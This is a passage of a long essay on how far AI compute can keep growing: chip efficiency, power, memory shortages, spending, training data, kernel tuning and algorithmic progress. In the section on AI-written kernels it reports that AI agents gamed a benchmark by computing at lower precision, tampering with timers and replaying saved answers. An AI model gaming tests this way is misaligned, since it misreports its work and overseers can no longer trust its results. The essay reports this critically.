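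Epoch AI says both that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year and that it doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, a 200-fold improvement would run out around 2038 at the faster rate and around 2043 at the slower one. With the pessimistic factor of 40 and the faster rate, it would run out in about 2033. The calculation leaves out optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing, which would recover the energy in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. None of these is close to replacing ordinary chips, but they do mean that the factor of 200 is a limit for one technology and not for computing in general.

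Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and electricity for five years of constant use cost about $3,000. Even if the chip had been free, computing on it would have been only about eleven times cheaper. Reducing the cost further would have required a more efficient chip or cheaper electricity.

### Dettmers's argument

The best-known case that AI hardware is close to its limits is Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for running models at low precision. He argues that graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that designers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers,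 8-bit numbers, and finally 4-bit numbers. He thinks there are no more such features to add.

His reason is that computing requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, but data still has to travel from memory to the arithmetic units, and longer distances take more time and energy. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. He says a designer could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to make them useful. He expects better ways of connecting chips within a rack to help until 2026 or 2027.

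Dettmers also makes an economic argument. Under scaling laws, steady progress requires exponentially growing compute. He argues that improving chips used to supply that growth, so spending only had to rise steadily, but that spending itself must now grow exponentially. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it became physically infeasible.

Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can perform, and that chips answering users' requests often use less than 10%. Models also lag behind hardware, since developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips. Both points are fair, and they make it unlikely that AI would have stalled in 2026 for want of better chips. But they don't address the claim that chips have stopped improving.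 Going from 20% to 100% would be a one-time fivefold gain, and how much of it programmers can get depends on software.

Epoch AI's price data show more directly that chips kept improving in value for money after 2018, by more than the items on Dettmers's list can explain. Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations at half the precision. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 still offers about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, even though the only new items on Dettmers's list in that period were lower-precision formats.

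These figures measure peak arithmetic, but Dettmers complains that memory can't keep up with it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a newer measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Memory and connections therefore improved faster than arithmetic, at least for this use. That is hard to reconcile with the view that hardware had no meaningful improvements left, although Dettmers did say the last gains would come from connections between chips.

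Dettmers's economic argument has held up better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has the compute used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year and the cost of training growing 3.5-fold. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of about 1.4 for everything except money. Spending has therefore done most of the work, and better chips alone come nowhere near sustaining the present pace. His deadline runs to the end of 2027, and so far training compute shows no sign of stopping. (He isn't dismissive of AI, either. A month after the essay he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.)

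### How fast total compute is growing

Most public figures on the global supply of AI chips come from Epoch AI, which infers them from company accounts and analysts' reports because chip companies rarely publish unit sales. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Over that time, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 10,000-fold. The largest run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies have said little about later runs, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

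The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026.

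Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. At 20% utilisation, 15 million H100s running for three months would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations, some 47 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and total capacity only 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of capacity doubles every year, and after five and a half years it would need every AI chip in the world. In practice the growth has to slow well before that, since companies also need chips for their customers and for experiments. The estimate is rough, but doubling or halving the utilisation or the length of the run moves the date by only a year.

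Individual companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 figure.

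### Electricity and building time

A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. Energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so each dollar spent on chips adds roughly as much demand for power as it did years ago. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible obstacles: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the minimum time each training step takes, however many chips share the work). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would supply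 enough electricity for runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

Later work has mostly supported that conclusion, with larger numbers for power. Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Total AI power capacity in the United States could rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up study from September 2025, found that growth could continue in investment, chips, data and energy. It listed a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as possible causes of a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still described the trends as "set to continue through 2030".

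Actual progress is about on course with the 2024 projection. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that size in early 2029. At fourfold growth, they would reach it in late 2029. In these studies, "feasible" means that the world could supply the inputs, but somebody would still have to order and pay for them.

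Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to build, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about a year. A company can install an ordinary cluster of chips within one or two years, while a site that needs more than a gigawatt may take three or more. Investors like to see one generation of AI pay off before they fund the next, so longer construction slows growth even when every generation succeeds. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that extrapolating the trend puts in 2030 would arrive in about 2035.

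Builders have been quicker than that analysis assumed. It gave late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have computing power equal to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. Two more doublings by January 2028 would take it to 6 million, well above the figure expected for Hyperion. Unless somebody finishes a larger site by then, the growth of single sites will have slowed, though a company could get around that by spreading a training run over several sites.

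### Packaging and memory

The tightest limits in the past two years have been on the supply of chip components. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which connects the two on a thin layer of densely wired silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the bottleneck after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging lines from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. All three large memory suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

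AI companies can't get much more advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory by outbidding other industries, because hardly any other industry uses them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. They could in principle multiply their use of those wafers by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but for more memory they have to wait until suppliers build factories. Processor wafers may also become scarce as the next generation of AI chips moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already described a shortage of these wafers in March.

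The cost figures give some support to Dettmers's emphasis on memory. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, memory, which supplies the arithmetic units with data, rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components, while processors stayed near 13 or 14%.

Shortages have so far slowed growth without stopping it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. Prices suggest that buyers would take many more. Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were still rising even for H100-generation chips, which were by then almost two generations old. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold, according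 to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They call their comparison difficult, but the rising prices for old chips also show that supply is short, and production currently limits compute more than demand does.

### Spending, and what happens if it stops growing

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, the four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Their longer-term commitments, together with Oracle's, came to more than $3 trillion by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

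The companies are running out of spare cash to fund this spending. Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow has turned negative, and in June Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of the five companies to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can still borrow. An August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but over a longer period it has to become one. Spending by the four companies rose 1.8-fold in 2026. Four more years at that rate would bring it to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch AI's projection for 2027, a little over $1 trillion, already implies slower growth.

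Suppose, then, that spending on chips stays exactly where it is while performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. The compute that companies buy each year still grows by 49%:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, recent trend | 5× | 5.2 months | about 3,100× |
| Compute of chips sold, recent trend | 2.5× | 9 months | 98× |
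| Flat spending, chips improve 49% a year | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 7.3× |
| Flat spending, chips improve 36% a year | 1.36× | 2.3 years | 4.7× |
| Flat spending, chips double every 2.5 years | 1.32× | 2.5 years | 4× |

Growth remains exponential in the last three rows, but it is much slower. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches the same conclusion from similar figures, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly once funding stops rising, sometime between 2027 and 2029. At Epoch AI's rates, growth in compute that now takes one year would take four.

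Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually, because companies would be adding large purchases to the smaller ones of earlier years. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then froze while chips kept improving, the stock would grow by 89% in the first year, 70% in the second and 54% in the fifth. After five years it would be about 12.6 times as large, before subtracting any chips companies retire. If chips stopped improving too, the stock would grow by a constant amount each year, rather than exponentially, until old chips needed replacing.

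The 49% might not hold if spending froze, and it could move in either direction. Nvidia charges a high margin. Google gets about two and a half times as much performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, largely because it pays close to the cost of production. Weaker demand could force Nvidia to cut prices, which would give buyers a one-time gain. But chip improvement has depended on ever more research, as Bloom and colleagues found, and chip companies pay for research out of sales. A long freeze would therefore probably slow the improvement of chips.

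### Training data

Training needs data as well as compute. Under the balanced scaling described earlier, developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text must grow about 2.2-fold. Under a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with as much compute as GPT-4's would use about 8 trillion tokens. A run with 10,000 times as much compute, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would use about 800 trillion.

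Developers may run out of text to train on. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. *Slowdown After 2028* treats this as a second limit that will slow progress at about the same time as flat funding. Developers can train on the same text several times or make models larger than is optimal for the amount of text, but both give less improvement for the same compute.

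Two ways of producing new training material have made the shortage less serious than it looked in 2024. One is synthetic data, which models write for other models to learn from. Dettmers's group wanted to train a model to repair software, but had only 32 graphics chips and a handful of people, too few to collect and check thousands of real bugs. They took working programs, picked a function at random, and told an existing model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of that function, which was usually false. The model found something to improve anyway. They had it write up the change as a bug report, asked it to solve the report from scratch, and compared the two solutions line by line to decide which examples to keep. Any collection of working code can supply examples in this way. On a particular company's code, the finished model could match or beat the model that had taught it.

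That result shows how cheaply one model can learn a skill from another. It is weaker evidence that synthetic data can improve the best models, because the teacher model was already stronger than the one the group was training.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a stronger teacher. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The supply of text matters much less because the model produces its own attempts. Since the first such "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Capability kept rising as public text ran short, but the difference can't all be due to new data, because compute was also growing and reasoning models use more of it on each answer.

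Developers now need a supply of problems that a program can check, and enough compute to run all the attempts at solving them. An attempt may run to many thousands of tokens and yield a single verdict of right or wrong, so this kind of training uses a lot of compute for each thing the model learns. Mathematics and programming offer almost unlimited problems with checkable answers. Work that needs judgment, such as the evaluations that METR's staff found useless, offers far fewer, and developers still depend on people to say what a good answer is in such work.

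## How much speed better programs can draw from the same chips

If chips improve more slowly, developers can still try to speed up the programs that run on them. Leiserson and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2020 with a single calculation. They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices (grids of numbers), first in plain Python and then with a series of faster programs. The last program ran about 60,000 times as fast as the first on the same machine. The example is relevant to AI because most of the work done on AI chips is matrix multiplication.

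### From six hours to under half a second

Schardl (2023), one of the paper's authors, teaches the example at MIT in smaller steps, with a slightly lower total of 53,292:

| Version of the program | Running time | Speed-up from this step | Share of the machine's peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 s | 6.5× | 0.09% |
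| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 s | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.0 s | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.3 s | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 s | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8× | 41.7% |

(The slides print 1.4 for the step that splits the matrices, but the running times give 2.3.)

Every version does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, but changing the language saves time spent on translation. Python interprets each instruction while the program runs and checks the type of every number before using it. Java translates the parts that run most often into the processor's own instructions as the program runs, and a C compiler translates the whole program beforehand. With its optimisation setting turned on, the compiler also removes redundant instructions.

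Two of the steps reduce how often the program fetches data from memory. The computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches numbers in small batches of neighbours. The original loops ran down the columns of one matrix, so the program used one number from each batch and wasted the rest. Reordering the loops makes the program read along the rows instead. Splitting the matrices into blocks helps because a small block fits in the fast memory beside the processor, where the program can use each number many times before fetching another. Together these two changes make the program about 15 times faster.

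The remaining steps use hardware that had been idle. The machine had 18 processor cores, but only one was in use until the loops ran in parallel. Vector instructions let each core process several numbers at once. Together, the additional cores and vector instructions account for a factor of about 59 in the speedup. This part of the gain comes from hardware improvements that chip designers had already made but the Python program didn't use.

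The final program reached 41.7% of the machine's peak rate, slightly ahead of Intel's professionally written library at 40.1%, according to FastCode's *mxm demo* (2024). After this speed-up of 53,292 times, any program doing the same arithmetic on that machine could run at most 2.4 times as fast as this one.

Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains from software, algorithms and chip design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* traces the waste to programmers who, for decades, saved their own time by adapting existing code, because next year's chips would make up for the lost speed. If each layer of adapted code is 80% as efficient as a custom program, twenty layers make the result nearly 100 times slower. Removing such layers may bring dramatic gains at first,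 but later improvements take a lot of effort and give less.

Neil Thompson, another author, pointed out that Google and Amazon run such large data centres that even small software improvements are worth making. This weakens the example as a forecast for AI, because companies with that incentive have already removed the worst of the waste. AI developers write in Python, but their programs mostly call fast, compiled code that specialists have tuned for years, so they start much closer to the table's fastest version than to its slowest.

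### The ceiling for a training run

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak rate that a program puts to use:

utilisation = operations the model needs per second ÷ peak operations per second

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ utilisation

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that needs about 58 billion operations for each token of text. Each of its Nvidia chips has a peak rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so no 16-bit program can train the model on more than about 43,000 tokens a second per chip. If a program already uses 40% of the peak, better code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

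Few developers publish the utilisation of their large training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so for a model released in November. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens and uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each one, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a large run, although Grok 4's was about 150 times larger. Beam's training ran at 21% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, or 18% after counting time lost to restarts, close to the 20% that Dan Fu gave as typical. Perfect code could therefore have made the training 4.8 times as fast, or 5.6 times if nothing had crashed.

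Reflection AI could double its utilisation from 21% to 42%, and again to 84%, but not a third time, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so even perfect code would add only about as much as one year of that growth.

A large run can't reach 100% utilisation. Chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another, and a model like Beam adds to the waiting because each token has to travel to the chips that hold the parts of the model it needs. Some of the apparent waste also has a purpose. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 Nvidia chips with a reported utilisation of 26%. To save memory, the program discarded intermediate results and calculated them again later. Counting that repeated work, utilisation was 33%.

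The ceiling rises when new chips arrive. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training the same large model at 368 trillion operations a second on an H100 and 1,233 trillion on a GB300, about 3.4 times the rate. The peak 16-bit rate rose only about 2.5-fold between these chips, so something else, perhaps better software or faster memory and links between chips, contributed a factor of about 1.3. If hardware stopped improving, the ceiling would stop rising, apart from any further gains from using fewer bits.

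### Attention and lower precision

Engineers get much of the extra speed by rewriting kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. They have worked especially hard on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.

For N tokens, attention produces a table of N × N scores. At 32,768 tokens, the table has more than a billion entries, far too many for the fast memory on the chip. Older kernels wrote the table to the slower main memory and read it back. FlashAttention, from 2022, works through the table in small tiles and never stores all of it, so it calculates the same result while moving much less data.

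*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which had created a new bottleneck. Blackwell's matrix units do twice as many operations per clock tick as the H100's. But attention also needs an exponential for every score, and the exponential unit on the B200, a Blackwell chip, is no faster than the H100's. For a typical tile of 128 × 128 scores, the H100's matrix units would need 2,048 ticks and its exponential unit 1,024, so the exponentials could be calculated while the matrix units were busy. On the B200 both need 1,024 ticks, and any delay in the exponentials holds up the matrix units. The new program overlaps the two kinds of work more tightly and calculates some exponentials on the chip's general arithmetic units, using a polynomial that is accurate enough.

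The kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a general tool for writing kernels. By October, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) had improved on it by 7.3% overall and by 3.1% for causal attention, in which each token can use only earlier ones, as in most language models. The best single result was 1,787 trillion operations a second, about 79% of peak, which leaves room for at most another 1.26-fold gain on that task.

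Storing numbers with fewer bits raises a chip's peak speed, provided the chip has circuits for it. The 4-bit training method in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* can exceed 100% utilisation because utilisation is still measured against the 16-bit peak. But the rest of the kernel limits the gain from faster arithmetic. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), 4-bit attention runs at about 3,100 trillion operations a second, which is less than twice the best 16-bit results rather than four times. Nvidia's B300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit peak of the GB200, yet it was slightly slower on one long-text test (2,945 trillion against 2,998 trillion).

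### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now do some of this tuning. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, made an important matrix kernel for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%.

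Many tests of AI-written kernels exaggerate the gains because they compare the kernels with slow code. On a set of 100 KernelBench problems, *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports average speed-ups of 22 times on one Nvidia chip and 16 times on another. The baseline was standard PyTorch code run one operation at a time, which is easy to beat. A few very large speed-ups also account for most of that average. The geometric mean, which is less affected by very large values, is about 2.7 on either chip, and only about 40% of the kernels ran more than twice as fast as the baseline.

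Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, chose a better yardstick. They took 235 problems from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest time the hardware allows for each:

shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline program and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. Nvidia's AI agents had a median score of 0.732 against the original PyTorch programs. Under the scoring formula, this means the typical AI-written kernel removed about 63% of the original program's running time above the hardware limit. Speed-up alone was a poor guide to how much room for improvement remained, since some kernels were ten times as fast as the original and still took more than ten times as long as the hardware required.

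The researchers also rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating. The most common trick was to calculate with fewer bits than the problem required. Other agents tampered with the timer, or saved the correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during the speed test. Claims of huge speed-ups from AI-written kernels are therefore more credible when the testers explain how they ruled out cheating.

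I'd expect AI's largest contribution here to be saving engineers' time.

Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the work on a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Each new generation of chips needs new kernels, and some H100 kernels won't run on Blackwell at all. Rewriting kernels faster therefore lets companies reach high utilisation on new chips sooner, but it doesn't raise the chips' maximum speed.

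### Fewer operations

A better algorithm gets the same result with fewer operations, so the chip's peak rate doesn't limit the gain. The most famous example is in matrix multiplication. The school method uses n³ multiplications to multiply two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices of 2 × 2 blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81.

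The smallest possible power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Decades of work had brought the best known value down to about 2.371. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) has since given a simpler proof. In November OpenAI published a second AI-written proof, that no lower value is possible. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. The second proof, which Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, works by contradiction. It starts from networks that sort a list and check it for repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such networks could be squeezed into one that is smaller than the task allows.

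A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), gives the lower bound from the second proof as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions a method uses. For the matrices in Leiserson's example, where n is 4,096, the school method needs about 69 billion (2³⁶) multiplications, and the lower bound is about 67 million (2²⁶). Any exact method that works for all matrices of that size therefore needs at least 1/1,024 as many multiplications as the school method. OpenAI also published a version of the proof, covering methods that don't use division, in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, but that would contradict the Lean version.

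Nobody knows a method that comes near this floor at practical sizes. An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, and it ignores any constant that multiplies the total. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned OpenAI's first proof into an explicit algorithm and calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. The algorithm rests on a way of obtaining c + 2 polynomial products (one of them only in part) from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Pass gives a formula for the exponent that each c can approach:

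exponent = 1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 this is 3, no better than the school method. It first beats the old record at c = 10, where it is 2.367, and approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. Getting close to any of these values also requires repeating the construction many times, which makes the basic blocks huge.

The new method is therefore not faster for the matrices AI uses, which usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. The previous record holder was already far too slow to use, and even if the new method's constant were as small, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would make it only 2.7 times faster than that at n = 4,096.

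Strassen's original method is more practical. One round saves an eighth of the multiplications and three rounds save a third, but the method requires extra additions and moves more data. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) tests a variant with up to three rounds on a laptop processor, using matrices of up to 16,384 rows, and cites earlier work that made Strassen's method effective on graphics chips. Three full rounds could give at most a 1.5-fold speed-up, and less if memory access already limits the chip's speed. More recent gains at small sizes are tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while two rounds of Strassen's method take 49.

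The 9/4 floor applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, but a developer who wants a good model doesn't have to do any particular set of multiplications. Beam, for instance, uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token. Neither the chip's peak rate nor the 9/4 theorem limits how much work a new model design or training method can avoid.

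## Measurements of algorithmic progress in language models

Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how much compute new model designs and training methods save.

### Estimates from published models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations for each image.

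Every estimate of this kind depends on its starting point, and the figure of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet's makers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the images, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain, even though the methods of 2019 would have been the same.

Ho and colleagues collected developers' published results for more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of error halved every eight to nine months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. But they credited algorithms with only 5–40% of the improvement in performance, and larger models and more training text with the rest, because compute had grown even faster than efficiency.

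Their method adds time to the scaling law from the first section, so that each year of progress counts as a larger model and more training text. In simplified form:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the year, and g and h are constant rates of progress. A regression finds the values of g, h and the other constants that best fit the published results. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows the effect of size, and comparing models of the same size from different years shows the effect of better algorithms.

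The two effects are hard to separate when the newest models are also the largest. Nobody in 2013 trained a model with as much compute as was used in 2023, so there is no data on how well a 2013 method would have worked at that scale. The formula assumes that a better algorithm gives the same advantage at every size. If some algorithms help more in larger training runs, the regression will count part of the effect of growing compute as algorithmic progress. Parker Whitfill criticised the estimate in 2025 because compute and measured efficiency are correlated in the published data. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain about tenfold, to roughly 2,000-fold.

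### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first posted in November 2025 and since revised), Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech investigate which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained their own models, so they could change the algorithm while keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

The main comparison is between two designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the transformer. The LSTM, which was the leading design before the transformer was introduced in 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed record of what it has read. The transformer is built around attention, and nearly all current language models use it.

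They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach an error of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest error that every version could reach. The gains from the newer components were modest:

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling numbers inside the model) before each layer's work instead of after it | 1.87× |
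| AdamW, a newer method for adjusting the parameters during training | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | under 1.05× |

The changes also produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains would predict. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes made since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7, but the experiment gave 7.9. (Individual training runs, instead of curves fitted through many runs, give 2.7 and 5.9.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts wouldn't fit together, so the test would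 exaggerate how much engines had improved. Similarly, multiplying speed-ups from separate papers will probably overstate their combined effect.

Some inventions were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might save a factor of 2. Better training data might save up to a factor of 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens might save about 1.6. These bring the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the estimate from published models.

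### A gain that grows with compute

Larger models explain much of the gap. The researchers trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and adjusted the size of the training steps for each design. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, from every error. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4 (5.3 before the subtraction), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

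The published fits make it possible to work out the gain at any size. For the LSTM and a transformer with older, 2017-style components, the removable error after C operations is

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Suppose the transformer uses C operations and the LSTM needs G times as many to reach the same error. Setting the two errors equal gives

39.7 × (G·C)^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

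G = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.022/0.067) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

The gain depends on C because the exponents differ. If they were equal, C would disappear from the result and the transformer would have the same advantage at every size. With the measured exponents, the advantage multiplies by about 4.5 each time compute grows a hundredfold:

| Transformer's compute (operations) | Removable error | Compute the LSTM would need | Gain |
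|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.8 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | about 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.9 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 2.8 × 10²² | about 280× |
| 10²² | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 1,290× |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments.

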